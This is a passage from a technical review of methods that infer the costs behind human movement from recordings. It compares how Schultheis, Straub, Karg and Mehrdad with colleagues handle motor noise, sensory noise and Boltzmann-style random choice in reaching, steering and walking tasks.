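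Only the noise model changes between the rows, so the comparison isolates the effect of signal-dependent noise. But it favors the new method, because the movements came from the same model that the method fits and the method received the true noise parameters. None of the three rows is a Boltzmann model, since they all assume an optimal controller that makes no random decisions.

The method also recovered costs accurately in a model of saccades and in 2,000 randomly generated control problems. It was less accurate when using only the hand's position data. The error rose to 0.04 for effort, 0.11 for final velocity and 0.26 for final force. The simulated movements hardly changed, however, which suggests that quite different penalties on velocity and force can produce nearly the same path.

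In their test on real reaches, Schultheis and colleagues had only position data, from published recordings of a rhesus monkey moving its hand from a central point to a target on the right. They judged that the fitted model's movements "convincingly look like the real data". The monkey's true costs are unknown, so the error in the inferred costs can't be measured. Visual resemblance is also a weak test, since the position-only simulations had shown that the wrong weights can produce the right path.

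Each likelihood evaluation took about a second for the reaching task. Because computing derivatives through the alternating solver is inefficient, the researchers used a derivative-free optimizer, which is practical for three weights but would be slow for dozens.

### Nonlinear tasks and random decisions

Straub and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to nonlinear tasks, such as moving an arm with two joints. Their method linearizes the dynamics and approximates the costs with quadratics around the recorded movement, so it doesn't have to search for a trajectory by repeatedly improving a guess, as a standard solver would. It needs only one backward pass for the controller and one forward pass for the filter and the likelihood, so derivatives also take little computation. Fitting took between half a minute and two and a half minutes per data set on one processor core.

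The person may also choose randomly, according to a maximum causal entropy policy. The predicted covariance of the next state and belief then has four parts:

$$\Sigma_t=J_b\Sigma_t^{(b)}J_b^\top+J_vJ_v^\top+J_wJ_w^\top+J_\xi J_\xi^\top$$

Each $J$ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how strongly one source of uncertainty affects the next step. From left to right, the sources are the researcher's uncertainty about the person's belief, motor noise, sensory noise and random decisions. Value-based noise and motor noise are therefore two terms in one likelihood, so an analyst doesn't have to decide in advance which one is real.

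Data from a single kind of movement may not be enough to distinguish random choice from motor noise. Suppose that movements with an average command of 4 have a variance of 0.36. All of it could come from random choice, or from motor noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the command. If movements with an average command of 8 have a variance of 0.84, a constant variance of 0.2 plus motor noise of 10% accounts for both. The constant part could still be either random choice or muscle noise that doesn't depend on the command. Raising the stakes could help separate these two, because the Boltzmann model predicts that the variance from random choice will shrink.

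Straub and colleagues did not test this separation in their experiments. They estimated the cost of effort, the cost of final velocity, the motor noise and the sensory noise, but not the amount of random choice. For each of four tasks, they drew 100 sets of parameters and simulated 50 movements with each set. The baseline was a maximum causal entropy method for the same linearized task. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

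| Task | Explicit noise and belief | Maximum causal entropy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The simulated data again came from the model that the new method fits.

#### Why the baseline did so badly

Motor noise is only one reason for the gap. The baseline also lacked the commands and had no model of what the person could observe.

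The baseline needs a motor command for each time step. Because the commands are missing from the data, it uses the ones that would have produced the recorded movement if there had been no noise. It therefore treats a random twitch as a choice that the policy has to account for, which leaves almost nothing for its motor noise parameter to explain. The new method uses the same estimated commands, but only to decide where to linearize.

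In the appendices, Straub and colleagues remove these handicaps by repeating the tasks with a simulated person who sees the state perfectly, and then also giving the baseline the true commands. They include the second test to show that the baseline is reasonable, but they report that its noise estimates in the reaching task remain poor even with the true commands. The appendices plot estimated against true values without summary errors, so they do not show how much of the gap each handicap explains. The 2021 comparison is better evidence about motor noise specifically, because nothing else changed.

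### Uncertainty mistaken for a liking for light

Leaving sensory noise out of the model can distort an inferred preference as much as leaving out motor noise. Straub and colleagues show this with a simulated person who has to reach a target in a room with one light. The person senses their own position less precisely as their horizontal distance from the light increases. With the setting they used, the standard deviation of an observation is 1 at 5 units from the light and 0.2 at 1 unit. The person therefore benefits from going to the light first, even if the target is in the other direction.

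The cost function includes a possible liking for light:

$$(x_T-p)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(\tfrac12u_t^2+c\,(x_{t,1}-5)^2\right)$$

where $p$ is the target, $x_{t,1}$ is the horizontal position and 5 is the position of the light. A positive $c$ means that the person wants to be near the light for its own sake. In the simulation $c$ was zero. The person still walked toward the light and then to the target, because their controller took uncertainty into account.

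From 100 such walks, both methods found the target. The new method also estimated $c$ and the sensory noise close to their true values. The baseline attributed the detour to a preference for the bright side of the room, because a controller that assumes perfect vision would make the detour only if $c$ were positive. A robot that learned this preference might lead the person toward that side even when the whole room was lit.

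This is a single example with $c$ equal to zero. Straub and colleagues also tried 100 other settings, all with a positive $c$. In those, the two methods estimated $c$ about equally well, and the baseline estimated the target more accurately and failed completely only on the sensory noise. The baseline therefore does not generally exaggerate a preference for light when one exists. But the case where $c$ is zero is the important one for an analyst who wants to know whether there is a preference at all.

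The new method represents the person's belief by a single Gaussian estimate, so it would probably do badly with someone who is unsure which of two places they are in. It also has the weaknesses of local linearization. Straub and colleagues expect that with many parameters, different combinations of values will explain the same behavior.

### When both the costs and the noise are unknown

This ambiguity is already severe in a linear task. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) estimates all cost weights and noise parameters together. It compares the observed mean and variance of position and velocity over time with the model's predictions, rather than using a likelihood for individual movements. The algorithm searches a grid of cost weights with the noise held fixed, then a grid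 of noise parameters with the costs held fixed, and repeats with finer grids. Every grid point requires solving the control problem again.

They tested it on a simulated hand moving in two dimensions. The fit was nearly perfect. The model accounted for at least 99.6% of the variation over time in every mean and variance except one, for which the figure was 96.5%. The parameters were much less accurate:

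| Parameter | Estimate compared with the true value |
|---|---|
| Motor noise that grows with the command | Within 3% |
| Effort weights | Off by 41% |
| Weight on final horizontal velocity | 4.9 times too large |
| Sensory noise for horizontal position | 685 times too large |

More data would not have helped, because the algorithm received the exact mean and variance that the true parameters produce. The sensory noise hardly affects the movement because the person's filter largely compensates for it. Karg and colleagues set out to reproduce the mean and variance and did so, but their results also show that this is not enough to recover the costs. The computation took 19.9 hours on eight cores, compared with about four minutes for a version in which all noise is constant.

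The motor noise, by contrast, was easy to identify because it affects both the average movement and the variance, as in the one-command example, whereas constant noise in a linear-quadratic task affects only the variance. Because the sensory noise is harder to identify, an analyst should measure it in a separate experiment if possible, or at least check how much the inferred costs depend on its assumed value.

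#### A comparison on human steering

*Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) applies the same algorithm to data from 14 people who turned a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving line. The line jumped every second, and each jump required a 120-degree turn of the wheel. These movements resemble reaches, with a single bell-shaped peak in speed. Each person made 14 repetitions in each direction.

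The researchers fitted three models of an optimal controller: one without noise, one with constant noise, and one with signal-dependent noise in both muscles and senses. The last described the movements best, by a statistically significant margin, and its advantage was clearest for people's average movements.

This is what we would expect if people plan for noise that grows with their commands. The average is also more reliable evidence than the variance, which has a standard error of about 39% when estimated from 14 repetitions. However, the signal-dependent model contains the other two as special cases, so it can fit any set of movements at least as well as they can. A fairer test is whether it predicts movements left out of the fitting. The study also does not test motor noise against value-based noise, since all three models assume an optimal controller and none is a Boltzmann model.

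### Human reaching without a noise model

Much of the work on inferring costs from human movement has no noise model. One common method guesses the cost weights, solves for the best movement, compares it with the recording and adjusts the guess. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can take days of computation. A faster method avoids solving for the best movement. The derivative of the total cost is zero at an optimum, so this method finds the weights that bring the derivative closest to zero along the recorded movement.

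Both methods treat the recorded movement as the one the person intended. In the one-command example, the derivative is zero at a movement of −9 only if the effort weight is zero, and at −3 only if the effort weight is twice the endpoint weight. These movements are one standard deviation on either side of the average, so ordinary motor noise would lead the methods to infer very different preferences for the same person from one trial to the next. Averaging many trials removes most of this variation but not the bias, because the average movement of −6 still implies a ratio of effort weight to endpoint weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

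Mehrdad and colleagues keep a Boltzmann likelihood but use the minimal-observation algorithm, which here compares each demonstration with only the most recent trajectory it has generated, instead of with all possible trajectories. They applied it to published recordings of seated people pointing at a vertical bar from five starting postures, moving only the shoulder and elbow. The cost is a weighted sum of seven candidates, including joint acceleration, torque and energy. They divided each movement into up to eight sections with separate weights, because people may care about different things at the start and end of a reach.

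For each posture, they learned the weights from 10 of one person's trials, then predicted that person's other 10 trials and 20 trials by a second person. The table gives the average error in the joint angles.

| Sections with their own weights | Training trials | New trials, same person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| 6 | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| 8 | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

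The improvement from one section to six also appears on new trials and for the second person, so it is not just overfitting. Going from six to eight helps only for the first person. The gain also varies by posture. On new trials, eight sections cut the error from 18.1 to 9.3 degrees for one posture, but only from 3.0 to 2.8 degrees for another.

These predictions of held-out human movements do not test the Boltzmann model's account of variability, because the learned weights produce one optimal movement for each starting position. Mehrdad and colleagues observe that the predicted movements scatter about as much as the real ones, but the scatter in the predictions can only come from differences in how the trials began.

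#### One cost function for everyone

In a follow-up, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) investigate whether 15 people share a cost function. They now let the weights change every two time samples, and compare this with an earlier fit to the same recordings in which the weights stay constant throughout each movement.

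| Who shares the weights | Number of cost functions | Average error over the five postures |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; separate weights for each person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| All postures of one person | 15 | 12.5° |
| Everyone, in all postures | 1 | 12.5° |
| Baseline with constant weights | | 15.7° |

The figures are plain averages of the results for each posture. Mehrdad and colleagues report a 27% reduction in error for the single shared cost function, based on an overall error of 11.17 degrees. But 11.17 degrees is also the result for one posture in a different condition, so it looks like a copying error. The results for the individual postures imply a reduction of about 20%.

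Even so, a single cost function for 15 people predicts their movements about as well as one for each person. This may be partly because the shared function came from 75 demonstrations and each personal one from only five. In all three conditions, joint acceleration had the largest weight, especially near the start and end of the reach. Mehrdad and colleagues take this as support for a common principle behind reaching movements.

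#### Changing preferences or constant noise?

Weights that change during a movement are also what an analyst would find if the preferences were constant and the model left out motor noise. Extend the one-command example to four moves, with the same constant effort weight of 1, an endpoint weight of 4 and motor noise of 50%. A person who plans for the noise makes exactly the same average movement as a noise-free person with these effort weights:

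| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent effort weight | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The extra effort penalty from noise rises toward the end because fewer moves remain to correct an error. A deterministic model whose weights can change will fit this person's average path perfectly, even on held-out trials. The analyst may then conclude that the person starts to dislike effort near the target, even though their preferences never change.

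The two explanations predict different behavior when the task changes. If the endpoint weight rises from 4 to 16 because accuracy matters more, the person with noisy muscles covers 76% of the remaining distance in the last move. The fitted weights predict 89%, because they omit the extra caution that a higher penalty for misses should produce.

Motor noise might therefore explain some of the rising weight on acceleration at the end of real reaches, but in this simple form it does not explain the high weight at the start. Noise might also explain why reaches are smooth, since the minimum-variance theory predicts smooth reaches from noise alone, without any cost on acceleration. The reaching studies cannot show whether either explanation is right, because they compare only deterministic models.

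Held-out movements could also be used to compare the Boltzmann model with explicit motor noise, provided the test scores the predicted scatter as well as the average path. In the one-command example, both models predict the same average movements from starts at 9 and 18, but a Boltzmann model with one β has to use the same variance for both. With the best shared variance, 22.5, its log-density for each new movement is on average 0.11 lower than the noise model's. After 50 new movements, half from each distance, the likelihood ratio would typically be about 260 in favor of the noise model. Real reaches would probably require more data, because people also correct errors during the movement and vary in where they aim.
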